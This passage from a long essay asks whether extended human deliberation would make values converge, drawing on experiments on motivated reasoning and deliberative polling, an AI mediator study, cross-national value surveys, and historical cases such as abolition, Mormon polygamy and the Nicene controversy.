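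### Does skill at reasoning help?

Toby Ord answered doubts about human reasoning by saying that people could improve it during the long reflection. A well-known experiment, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), gives a reason to worry about that. It tested two competing explanations of public conflict over science. The first is that people disagree because they lack knowledge or can't reason well about evidence. The second is that they reason well enough, but use their ability to protect the beliefs that mark them as members of their group.

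The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers, and then a table of invented results. In one version the table described a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Only 75 per cent of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not. The cream can seem to work at a glance because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who improved. Most participants got the answer wrong, though numerate people did better than the rest. Other participants saw the same figures presented as evidence about whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had more or less crime. The researchers varied which conclusion the figures supported, so the correct answer sometimes suited liberals and sometimes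 conservatives.

Kahan and colleagues found that when the problem was about guns, people did better if the correct answer favoured their own politics, and that this gap was larger among the most numerate. Among people with low numeracy scores, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people with high scores, the difference was about 45 points. The likely explanation is that everyone starts with the tempting wrong answer, and numerate people check it and discover the mistake only if they dislike it.

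If skill in reasoning makes political bias worse, a society of much better reasoners might be more divided than ours. But the evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that the bias exists. Several teams have tried to replicate the effect, including Persson and colleagues in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), who set their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave a similar task about immigration to 746 people in Western Europe. The participants reasoned in a politically slanted way, but the study did not find that the most numerate were more polarised. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported in 2023 that they found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans.

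Two psychologists wrote that they had been unable to reproduce the effect. In response, *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was similar enough to the original to be conclusive.

Some of the bias also has an innocent explanation. A person who has read ten studies concluding that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to check an eleventh more carefully if it concludes the opposite, and someone who has read ten studies on the other side has equally good reason to check one that favours bans. Both will catch more mistakes in results they did not expect. This can happen without any group loyalty, because the two people start from different beliefs, as in Aumann's puzzle about different priors. Different starting beliefs and group loyalty look much alike from the outside, but they call for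 different remedies. A shared body of evidence would help honest people with different histories much more than it would help people who are protecting their place in a group.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

These experiments tested people one at a time. In a long reflection, people would talk to one another, mostly to those they already agreed with. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado in small groups, some from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each person recorded a private opinion before and after the group talked and tried to agree on an answer.

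On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within each group grew more alike. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, emphasise that even the participants' anonymous answers became more extreme and more uniform, so they were not just performing for their neighbours. Someone who visited only Boulder or only Colorado Springs would have seen discussion bring people closer to consensus, even though the two cities ended up further apart than before.

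The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already collected many examples of this pattern, which psychologists call group polarisation. Sunstein (2000) described it as a striking regularity that writers on deliberation had largely neglected. One explanation is that people like to be at least as committed as the others in their group, so when they learn where the group stands, they move a little further in that direction. Wei Dai's account of competitive displays of virtue relies on much the same motive.

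Another explanation, which doesn't depend on vanity, is that like-minded people start out knowing more arguments for their own side than against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten good arguments on each side. Six people who agree each know three arguments for their side and one against, picked at random. If they share everything they know, each will on average have heard about 8.8 arguments for their side and 4.7 against. The difference has grown from two arguments to about four, so people who judge by that difference will become more confident. If three of the six came from each side instead, everyone would hear about 7.5 arguments for each side.

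In this example, a longer or larger discussion would eventually help if members mentioned the arguments against their own side, because they would run out of new arguments for the favoured side first. With enough like-minded people, all twenty arguments would come up. But members of a faction would have reason not to mention the opposing arguments.

The Colorado experiment was small and covered three American controversies. Its groups were like-minded and had no balanced briefing, and the organisers asked them to reach a joint answer. Any of these conditions could have contributed to the result. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, has spent more than thirty years running discussions that differ on all of them.

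### Deliberative Polling

Fishkin's method, Deliberative Polling, tries to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. It works as follows:

1. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite the people in it to an event, usually with payment and travel expenses.
2. Advisers with opposing views check a briefing document that sets out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each.
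3. The organisers divide the participants at random into small groups, where trained moderators make sure that everyone can speak and try not to reveal their own opinions.
4. The groups agree on questions and put them to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants fill in the original survey again, in confidence. Nobody asks the groups for a verdict, so nobody needs to give way for the sake of unity.

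In September 2019, just over 500 registered voters from across the United States met in Texas for a long weekend that the organisers called America in One Room. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A separate group of voters answered the same surveys without attending, so that Fishkin's team could allow for changes unrelated to the event.

Some changes were very large. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent, a result Colorado Politics (2026) repeats from Fishkin's latest book. Democrats became less enthusiastic about some expensive new programmes, such as a government bond for every newborn child. Each party's supporters also warmed to the other's by more than ten points on a hundred-point scale.

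According to Colorado Politics, many of the Republicans had worried that immigrants didn't pay taxes and might commit crimes. They learned that undocumented immigrants pay sales and payroll taxes and have low crime rates. If this is why they changed their minds, their beliefs about immigrants changed, but their concern about crime and fairness may have stayed the same. Someone who thinks a country must enforce its borders whatever the consequences would have heard nothing that weekend to refute that principle. Two in five of the Republicans still supported the policy.

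Fishkin and his colleagues followed the participants for about a year. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that those who had deliberated differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they voted in the 2020 presidential election. The researchers attribute this to greater engagement with politics. A weekend of deliberation can therefore influence what people do a year later, although votes alone can't show whether Republicans and Democrats stayed closer together on policy. In 2021 the team ran a larger event online, in which nearly a thousand people discussed climate and energy in small groups moderated by software. Members of both parties moved towards supporting more action on climate change.

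### What keeps these groups from splitting?

Sunstein accepts that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and credits their setting, especially the materials that present claims on each side. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined whether opinions in small groups became more uniform, moved towards the nearer extreme, or moved towards the views of more privileged members. Across 21 Deliberative Polls, they found that none of these distortions was routine or strong.

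They judge deliberation by whether it moves people towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, which are much the same as the conclusions of idealised reflection, but nobody can observe those attitudes. The study can rule out three obvious distortions, but a group could avoid them all and still move away from those attitudes, perhaps because the briefing left out a good argument that none of the advisers had thought of.

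We can't tell from comparing Texas with Colorado which safeguard matters, because the two differed in so many ways. A Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) came closer to answering this. All of their groups were like-minded, but some had a facilitator and rules for discussion and others simply talked. The groups that simply talked became more extreme, and the facilitator and rules reduced this tendency. If the result holds more widely, a facilitator and rules can limit polarisation even without mixing people who disagree. That is encouraging, because utilitarians will often prefer to talk to other utilitarians. But they would still have to accept the rules, and a faction preparing for a contest may not want its members to hear the other side fairly.

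Deliberation is harder for mixed groups where the division is older and has cost lives. In January 2007, less than a decade after the peace agreement in Northern Ireland, organisers held a Deliberative Poll in Omagh, a town where a bomb had killed 29 people in 1998. Robert Luskin, Ian O'Flynn, Fishkin and David Russell describe the event in *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (2014). A sample of 127 parents, Catholic and Protestant, spent a day discussing the future of local schools. Most children in Northern Ireland attend schools with few pupils from the other community, and falling pupil numbers had made it expensive to keep so many separate schools open.

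The parents learned a good deal about the subject and became more supportive of cooperation between the two communities' schools. The share who thought most people in the other community were open to reason also rose, from about two fifths to more than half.

That change may matter more than anything the parents concluded about schools. If a single day of discussion makes people more willing to believe their opponents are reasonable, repeated meetings might keep mistrust below the level at which O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated scientists split into camps. But the parents' new trust may not have survived a return to separate neighbourhoods and newspapers. The organisers had also picked a subject on which the two sides had a common interest, good schools, rather than asking whether Northern Ireland should remain in the United Kingdom.

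### A machine as mediator

Moderators are expensive, and a discussion among billions of people would need many of them. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI system as a possible substitute in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rules are legitimate when the people they affect could agree to them in free discussion.

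More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, mostly in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model turned these opinions into several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election among the statements and showed the group the top-ranked ones. Members criticised the winning statement, the system revised it, and they voted again.

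Participants preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Group members were also less divided after the process. The researchers found that the revised statements gave weight to critics in the minority instead of only repeating the majority's opinion.

This result is early and easy to overinterpret. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Group members mostly dealt with the machine rather than each other, so they had little chance to build the kind of trust that developed in Omagh. The machine also did not check facts. It was designed to find wording that people would endorse, and people can endorse a sentence because it is true, fair, or vague enough to fit what each of them already thinks. If everyone in a group had shared the same mistaken belief about animals, a statement repeating it could have won unanimous approval.

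In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud see such systems as helpful for discovering what people might agree on, but warn against letting them make binding decisions or using them to justify decisions already made. People would be strongly tempted to do both in a long reflection, and a system that is good at finding wording people accept may also be good at persuading them.

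### Agreeing about the disagreement

None of these events led all their participants to the same conclusion, and most did not try to. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that deliberation should aim instead at meta-consensus, which is agreement about what the dispute is about and which positions in it are reasonable. In the dispute over animals, people reach meta-consensus on values if each side accepts that both animal suffering and human livelihoods are legitimate concerns, even if they weigh them differently. They reach it on beliefs if they agree which claims about animal minds are credible enough to take seriously, and on options if they agree which policies are worth considering and how those policies relate to one another.

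Agreement on how options relate can make a collective decision possible when people still want different things. Imagine three equal factions that must choose whether to settle the galaxy now, later or never:

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionists | Now | Later | Never |
| Gradualists | Later | Never | Now |
| Purists | Never | Now | Later |

Two factions out of three prefer "now" to "later", two prefer "later" to "never", and two prefer "never" to "now". Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another, so whoever controls the order of the votes can control the result. To get "now", the chair holds a vote between "later" and "never", which "later" wins, and then a vote between "later" and "now". To get "never", the chair starts with "now" against "later", which "now" wins, and then holds a vote between "now" and "never".

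Suppose that after discussion the purists agree that the real issue is how soon to act. They still want "never" most, but they now prefer "later" to "now". "Later" then beats both alternatives whatever the order of the votes, so the chair can no longer decide the outcome, even though no faction has changed its first choice. The factions' preferences have become single-peaked, which means that the options lie along one line and each faction likes an option less the further it is from that faction's favourite.

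Real discussions do seem to have this effect. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) found that, in a series of Deliberative Polls, participants' preferences came closer to being single-peaked. The change was greatest on issues that people had not thought much about beforehand, and among people who had learned most. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) describe a citizens' jury in which twelve Australians spent several days discussing what to do about a rough road through a rainforest in Queensland. By the end, jurors with similar values and beliefs were more likely to favour similar options. Before the discussion, public argument had focused on symbols, and people's choices had matched their own concerns less well.

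Deliberation probably produces this kind of agreement more readily than agreement on values, although the comparison is indirect because these studies rarely measure people's deepest values before and after. The purists had to give up much less than if they had adopted the expansionists' view of the good life. The rainforest jurors could agree on which considerations mattered without agreeing on how much each mattered. In America in One Room, the most striking changes concerned policies whose effects people had misunderstood. These results are encouraging for useful agreement but give little reason to expect full agreement.

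Meta-consensus also has a danger that Chantal Mouffe would recognise. People who agree on which positions are reasonable also agree on which ones they need not discuss. Free citizens in Aristotle's Athens might have reached a meta-consensus on how to treat slaves that included every option except abolition.

### From a weekend to ten thousand years

A weekend in Texas or an hour with an online questionnaire is very different from a reflection lasting centuries. Some of the differences make agreement more likely in the longer reflection, and others make it less likely.

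Short experiments probably underestimate how much people can learn. Cohen's students could not look up the welfare plan, or find out afterwards what had influenced them and try again. Kahan's participants saw only one table and had no chance to study others or discuss them with a statistician. Given years, some of them would have discovered their mistakes. Short events also greatly understate the effects of politics. Five hundred strangers who meet for a weekend have no time to form parties, choose leaders or punish members who speak to the other side. Any good feeling between them may not last, either. Erik Santoro and David Broockman (2022) paired Americans with supporters of the other party for a friendly conversation, and found that the warmth it created had largely gone three months later. So the experiments on loyalty may make people look more stubborn than they are, and the Deliberative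 Polls make long discussion look more peaceful than it would be.

The topics used in these studies mostly make agreement look too easy. Suppose two voters believe that immigrants raise the crime rate, but one cares three times as much about crime as the other. They will disagree about how much to spend on keeping immigrants out. If both learn that immigrants commit few crimes, this difference no longer affects the decision. Policies often leave room for this kind of agreement because people want them for their effects, and research can show whether those effects occur. A choice between a galaxy of art and a galaxy of bliss leaves much less room, since people may know exactly what each would be like and still disagree. On the other hand, most of these studies used American controversies on which the parties had taken positions years before, and a question new to everyone would at least begin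 without that history.

Low stakes exaggerate partisan bias in questionnaires and make Deliberative Polls look too hopeful. People answering a questionnaire lose nothing by giving the answer that flatters their party. When John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, the gap between the parties shrank sharply. Some of what looks like biased belief is therefore closer to cheering for one's side, and people might give it up when accuracy matters to them. A long reflection probably wouldn't make it matter. The outcome would be immensely important to humanity, but one person among ten billion would have almost no chance of changing it and a very good chance of losing friends by siding with the other camp. Each person would have about as little reason to be accurate as Kahan's participants had. Faction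 leaders, however, would have every reason to care who won. They have little to gain from interfering with a Deliberative Poll now, because governments are usually free to ignore the result. If the result decided what happened to the galaxy, factions would try to influence the briefing papers, the choice of experts and the training of the moderators.

The organiser's influence is the hardest factor to account for. Cohen and Kahan designed tasks to expose bias. Their participants saw invented evidence and could not ask questions, which makes people look worse than they might in a fair discussion. Fishkin designs events to bring out people's best thinking. He and his colleagues choose the subject, draw the sample, recruit advisers from each side and pay for the hotel, and they have no stake in whether participants end up for or against a carbon tax. Participants accept these arrangements partly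 because the organisers come from outside the dispute. In a long reflection, whoever chose the questions and approved the briefings would have their own views about what humanity should become. Participants would have to agree on whom to trust with the job before they could discuss anything else.

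## Have values come together over past centuries, by argument or by force?

Experiments on deliberation last hours or days, so evidence about how moral disagreement changes over centuries has to come from history. Large populations have sometimes come to share values they once fought over. It is usually harder to establish whether argument or force was the cause, because people who win by force tend to have arguments too, and those with good arguments often seek a government to enforce their values.

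### What surveys have measured since 1981

Researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people in 105 countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two scales capture much of the difference between countries. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and obedience, to secular-rational values, which do not. The second runs from survival values, which put security and conformity first, to self-expression values, which put personal freedom and tolerance first.

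In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel attribute movement along these scales to changes in how people live. When workers move from farms to factories, their societies tend to become more secular. When they move from factories to offices and services, people come to value self-expression more, because those who grew up safe and educated can give more weight to freedom. If this is right, young people in countries that have grown rich should differ from their elders and stay different as they age. Surveys of 81 societies showed this pattern, while in poor countries without much growth the young and the old gave similar answers. Inglehart and Welzel add that the process can reverse if survival becomes uncertain again.

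Countries' values can change in the same direction without the gaps between them narrowing. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, cultural change, and the persistence of traditional values*, found that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past still influences a country's values after its economy has developed. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes countries' relative positions as "astoundingly stable", even though populations that become richer and better educated tend to move towards secular and self-expressive values.

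Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values had converged, using survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 questions about values that interviewers had asked in all seven waves of the survey, converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated how widely the country averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, puts the overall increase at 28 per cent. Opinions about tolerance and personal freedom moved apart most.

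| Question | Increase in the spread between countries |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? | 42% |

Surveys show that some countries' values have moved further apart. In the first Australian survey, 39 per cent of people named obedience as an important quality in a child, and in the most recent one 18 per cent did. In Pakistan the share rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Other countries moved in the same direction but by different amounts. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both ratings rose by about half, which widened the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.30.

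The survey has added countries over time, which could have made values appear to diverge. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that supplied data in each of the last three full decades. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the 2010s did not differ significantly from the 2000s, so divergence seems to have slowed.

Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike relative to distant ones. Countries whose citizens agree with one another also tend to hold values further from those of the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians have come to agree more on divorce and abortion, while people in China and Ghana have formed a consensus around different values. Likewise, the discussion groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs came to agree more internally as they moved further apart from each other.

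Divergence over forty years may be one stage of a longer convergence. Suppose ten countries all start at 0.1 on a scale of acceptance and jump, one after another, to 0.8. The standard deviation, which Jackson and Medvedev used to measure spread, is zero at the start, reaches 0.35 when five countries have moved, and returns to zero when all ten have. Their data fit the first half of this process, but they fit a world in which some countries never make the jump equally well. Pakistan's movement on obedience is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

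Talhelm, a psychologist who studies culture, thinks growing wealth sometimes reinforces people's existing values by giving them the means to act on them. His main example is China, where southern farmers grew rice, which required neighbours to share water and labour, and northern farmers grew wheat, which required less cooperation. Between 1982 and 2020, China's income per person rose roughly a hundredfold, while the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and signs of close family life, such as three generations in one home, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Talhelm does not expect this pattern everywhere. Birth rates fall in most countries as they grow richer, and values within the European Union became more similar between 1992 and 2011.

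The findings also depend on which questions and countries are compared. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared 18 countries in the late 1990s and the early 2010s. They too found that opinions about homosexuality, abortion and divorce had moved apart. But the qualities parents wanted in their children had become more similar, and differences over the importance of work, family and religion had stayed about the same.

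Researchers also dispute whether the same survey answer means the same thing in different countries. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that an index of values can be useful even if it fails the standard statistical tests for this. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the arguments for this view are mistaken. The dispute casts more doubt on the size of the gap between Canada and Hong Kong than on the direction each has moved.

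New data will allow another test of whether countries' values are converging. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026, and fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in December 2025. The research organisation diaNEOsis has published results for Greece, but testing for convergence requires results from more than one country.

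### Is the liberal trend a discovery?

The American philosopher Michael Huemer looks at a period much longer than four decades and sees evidence for moral realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he replies to philosophers who think that genes and culture explain people's moral beliefs, and that people would therefore hold the same beliefs whether or not they were true.

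Huemer uses "liberal values" to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting the individual, and opposing needless violence and coercion. Over the centuries, many societies have abandoned slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest, and have given women the vote. He argues that genes change too slowly to explain this, and that random cultural drift would not keep going in the same direction on so many issues. He concludes that people are gradually recognising moral truths. If so, history has already been something like a slow, disorderly version of the long reflection, and a better organised one should go further.

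In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer other explanations for the spread of liberal values. There may have been a single wave of liberal change, which began in countries that happened to become powerful. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. If liberal values did spread in a single wave, the number of liberal countries is weak evidence that reflection leads to shared values, because countries that copied a few powerful ones provide only a few independent judgements.

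Economic conditions might also explain the trend. If industrial societies prosper when they educate everyone and let people choose their work, liberal societies will tend to grow richer and others will imitate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a trend might stop if machines made human labour worthless. Countries may also have adopted similar values because sharing them makes trade easier and war less likely. Neither explanation requires liberal values to be true.

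Huemer's critics also object that modern people are poor judges of whether values have improved, because they got the values they judge by from that same history. If societies everywhere had slowly moved from equality to strict hierarchy, a philosopher could have written Huemer's paper with "hierarchical" in place of "liberal", and readers would have found the list of improvements convincing. Astronomers also judge past theories by present ones, but they can check the present ones by predicting eclipses, while Huemer has no equally independent check on present values.

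The trend also looks less steady from some moral viewpoints. Utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness may regret that families became smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if American women had continued to have at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. Anyone who gives much weight to animal suffering could conclude that humanity's treatment of the weak has become worse overall.

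In *Testing Moral Progress*, Robin Hanson says he thinks rising wealth explains changes in values much better than the slow discovery of moral truth does. He also doubts that moral opinion varies less now than it did thousands of years ago. He writes, "What we've seen is change, not convergence." Hanson warns that comparing rich and poor people within one country can miss the effect of wealth. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even where the rich and the poor within a society have about the same number.

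Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that anti-realism explains the historical record better than Huemer's realism does. A person can reject realism and still believe in moral progress. The book *Moral Teleology* rejects a realist account of modern moral improvements and explains them by cultural evolution, but it still defends a moderate belief in moral progress.

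The survey evidence is a problem for both sides. If wealth alone made people liberal, or if education and leisure helped them see moral truths, Hong Kong should have caught up with Canada as it grew rich. Huemer could reply that tradition or government pressure slows the discovery in some places, but then he needs a way to identify such obstacles other than noticing where liberal values have failed to spread. The general trend fits too many explanations to settle the matter, and particular cases better show what changed people's minds.

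### The abolition of slavery

The strongest case that argument changed values is the abolition of slavery. In the 1750s the American Quaker John Woolman travelled from farm to farm, trying to persuade other Quakers to free the people they owned. Many did, at considerable loss to themselves. In 1776 the Quakers' governing body in Philadelphia decided to expel members who still refused. So even here pressure played a part, but it came from a community that was already largely persuaded.

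In 1787 a mostly Quaker committee in London began a national campaign against the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence in the ports, including shackles and records of how many sailors died on slave ships. The campaigners printed a diagram showing how tightly traders packed people into one ship, the *Brookes*, and Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement. By 1792 Parliament had received 519 petitions with about 400,000 signatures. More than 10,000 people had signed an early petition in Manchester. They had little to gain from abolition, and some stood to lose by it because the town's manufacturers sold cloth to slave traders.

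Parliament still took until 1807 to ban the slave trade. A year earlier, abolitionists had stopped much of it with a bill they presented as a war measure that would deprive France and its allies of labour for their colonies. In 1833, after a large uprising in Jamaica, Parliament agreed to free most of the enslaved people in Britain's colonies and voted £20 million in compensation to their owners. Moral argument had built public support for abolition, but the laws passed when campaigners could also appeal to fear and self-interest.

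Abroad, Britain relied much more on power. It paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty and pressed other governments to let British officers search their ships. Over about sixty years, the Royal Navy seized roughly 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. Traders still carried around three million people across the Atlantic after 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income each year and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives. Losses that large make the effort hard to explain as disguised self-interest.

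British naval pressure stopped the slave trade to Brazil decades before most Brazilian politicians were ready to give up slavery. Under a treaty with Britain, Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831, but officials ignored the law so openly that Brazilians still say "for the English to see" of a rule that nobody means to enforce. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized ships there. Brazil passed a stronger law within months, and arrivals fell from more than 50,000 people in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Slavery itself lasted until 1888, when Brazil abolished it after a domestic antislavery campaign and the escape of large numbers of enslaved people from the plantations.

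When a government yields to naval pressure, that is little evidence of which side has the better arguments. In 1713 Britain used a peace treaty to get Spain to grant it the right to supply Spanish colonies with enslaved Africans, and in 1817 it used another treaty to get Spain to restrict the same trade. Britain's aims had changed, partly because many of its people had come to think slavery was wrong, but the same pressure would have worked equally well for the opposite aim.

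Historians disagree about whether abolition would have happened anyway. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies lost economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown emphasises chance. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without acting on it. Brown thinks the American Revolution helped turn this dislike into a movement, because Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty and opposing slavery became a way to prove one's virtue.

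In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that slavery could have lasted much longer. He notes that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labour on a huge scale, so industrial economies do not make it obsolete. But opposition to slavery had several sources. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, ten years before the London committee met. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, who did not need abolitionist writing to know that slavery was wrong, began the revolt that created Haiti. Abolition somewhere therefore seems likely in many versions of history, but it is harder to imagine it happening almost everywhere within about a century without a dominant naval power that happened to favour it.

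### The end of Mormon polygamy

Members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints changed their view of marriage under much more direct pressure. Joseph Smith, the church's founder, taught that God had commanded some men to take several wives. Church leaders announced the practice publicly in 1852, after most members had moved to what became Utah Territory, where they were a large majority.

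Congress banned polygamy in the territories in 1862, and in 1879 the Supreme Court ruled that religious belief did not excuse breaking the ban. An 1882 law made it easier to convict polygamists and took away their right to vote or hold office. Courts sent more than a thousand men to prison. In 1887 Congress dissolved the Mormon Church as a legal corporation and authorised the government to seize most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld that law in May 1890.

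That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, declared that he would obey the law and advised members to do the same. He later said God had shown him that otherwise the church would lose its temples and its leaders would be imprisoned. Utah became a state in 1896, with a constitution that forbade polygamy forever. Some leaders secretly approved new plural marriages for more than a decade, until the church began to expel people who entered them.

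The descendants of the people who gave way seem to hold the new view sincerely. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, 86 per cent of American Mormons called polygamy morally wrong, though about four generations earlier Mormon men had gone to prison to defend it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this case to argue that pressure to conform outwardly often eventually changes what people believe.

Some people, including women who had lived in polygamous marriages, also made serious arguments against polygamy. But the reversal came after the court decisions and the threat to the temples, and nothing suggests that arguments persuaded church leaders in the summer of 1890. If Congress had left Utah alone, members might have abandoned polygamy later for other reasons, or they might still practise it, as small groups that broke away from the church do.

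### China's Hundred Schools of Thought

Force can also end a debate without settling which view is right. Between roughly the sixth and third centuries BCE, Chinese thinkers argued about how people should live and how rulers should govern. Confucians stressed family duty, ritual and good character. Mozi's followers wanted people to care for everyone impartially and judged policies by their benefits to all. Legalists trusted strict laws and punishments, while the writers later known as Daoists distrusted most attempts to improve society. MacAskill compares this period to molten glass that could still take many shapes, and thinks the present is similar.

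Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that much of this period is also known as the Warring States. Rival kingdoms fought one another almost constantly, and a thinker who displeased one ruler could look for work with another. He sees a similar mixture of war and intellectual creativity in Machiavelli's Italy. Schliesser thinks variety of opinion benefits from the absence of an empire, though he does not think it requires war. The worldwide institutions that Stocker and Hanson think a long reflection would need might therefore reduce variety, as an empire does.

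The state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. Eight years later its chief minister, Li Si, persuaded the First Emperor to order the burning of most privately owned philosophical and historical books. Court scholars could keep their copies. The dynasty collapsed soon afterwards, and its successor, the Han, at first tolerated several schools of thought.

Government jobs, rather than book burning, brought lasting change in China. In 136 BCE Emperor Wu limited the official teaching posts at his court to specialists in five classic texts associated with Confucius. Twelve years later he founded an academy to train students for government service, which eventually grew from 50 students to many thousands. Ambitious families could still read Mozi, but they had much better reasons to teach their sons the classics. From the fourteenth century until 1905, candidates in the imperial examinations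 had to know one Confucian philosopher's commentaries on these and related texts.

The followers of Mozi were among the Confucians' main rivals, but they disappeared as an organised school. No record shows that anyone refuted them. They may have been in decline before Emperor Wu's reforms, since rulers had valued them partly for their skill in defending small cities, and an empire no longer needed that skill.

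Historians now doubt that Confucianism triumphed all at once. Liang Cai has shown that few of Emperor Wu's highest officials were Confucian scholars, and Legalist methods of government survived, described in Confucian language. Daoism later became an organised religion, and Buddhism spread from India. State sponsorship limited which views could lead to a career, but it did not make everyone think alike.

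### Christian doctrine as a debate lasting centuries

The closest historical parallel to a long reflection may be the debate among Christians about the nature of Christ. Learned and sincere people argued about it for centuries and accepted many of the same texts as authoritative. Most believed there was a true answer and that eternal life might depend on it, but they also had rulers who wanted the debate to end.

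The dispute began in Alexandria, where a priest named Arius taught that God the Father had created the Son, so the Son had not always existed. His bishop held that the Son was fully divine and eternal. The emperor Constantine, who had recently won control of the whole Roman Empire and wanted a united church, summoned perhaps 300 bishops to Nicaea in 325. They adopted a creed in which they declared that the Son was "of one substance" with the Father. All but two of the bishops finally signed, and Constantine exiled those two along with Arius.

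This near-unanimity did not last. Many bishops disliked the phrase, which is not in the Bible and seemed to some of them to deny any difference between Father and Son. Over the next half-century, the official position changed with the ruler.

| Emperor | View he supported | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Constantine (died 337) | The Nicene creed, though he later softened towards its opponents | Recalled Arius from exile and banished Athanasius, the creed's chief defender |
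| Constantius II (337–361) | The Son is "like" the Father | Pressed two large councils to accept this wording in 359 |
| Julian (361–363) | None, since he rejected Christianity | Let exiled bishops from all sides return |
| Valens (in the East, 364–378) | The Son is "like" the Father | Exiled many supporters of Nicaea |
| Theodosius I (379–395) | The Nicene creed | Ordered his subjects to accept it in 380 and gave its supporters the churches |

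Theodosius called about 150 eastern bishops to Constantinople in 381, and they confirmed the teaching of Nicaea. He had already dismissed the city's bishop for refusing to accept it. The council's decision therefore gives little evidence of what bishops would have concluded if they had been free to choose.

Argument won support for the Nicene creed that imperial orders had not. In 362 Athanasius and his allies met in Alexandria and agreed that people who used different words might hold the same belief. Over the following years three theologians from Cappadocia, in what is now Turkey, distinguished the one divine substance from the three persons who share it. This reassured many who had feared that the creed erased the difference between Father and Son. Theodosius could draw on a broad coalition that Constantine had lacked, which may be one reason his settlement lasted.

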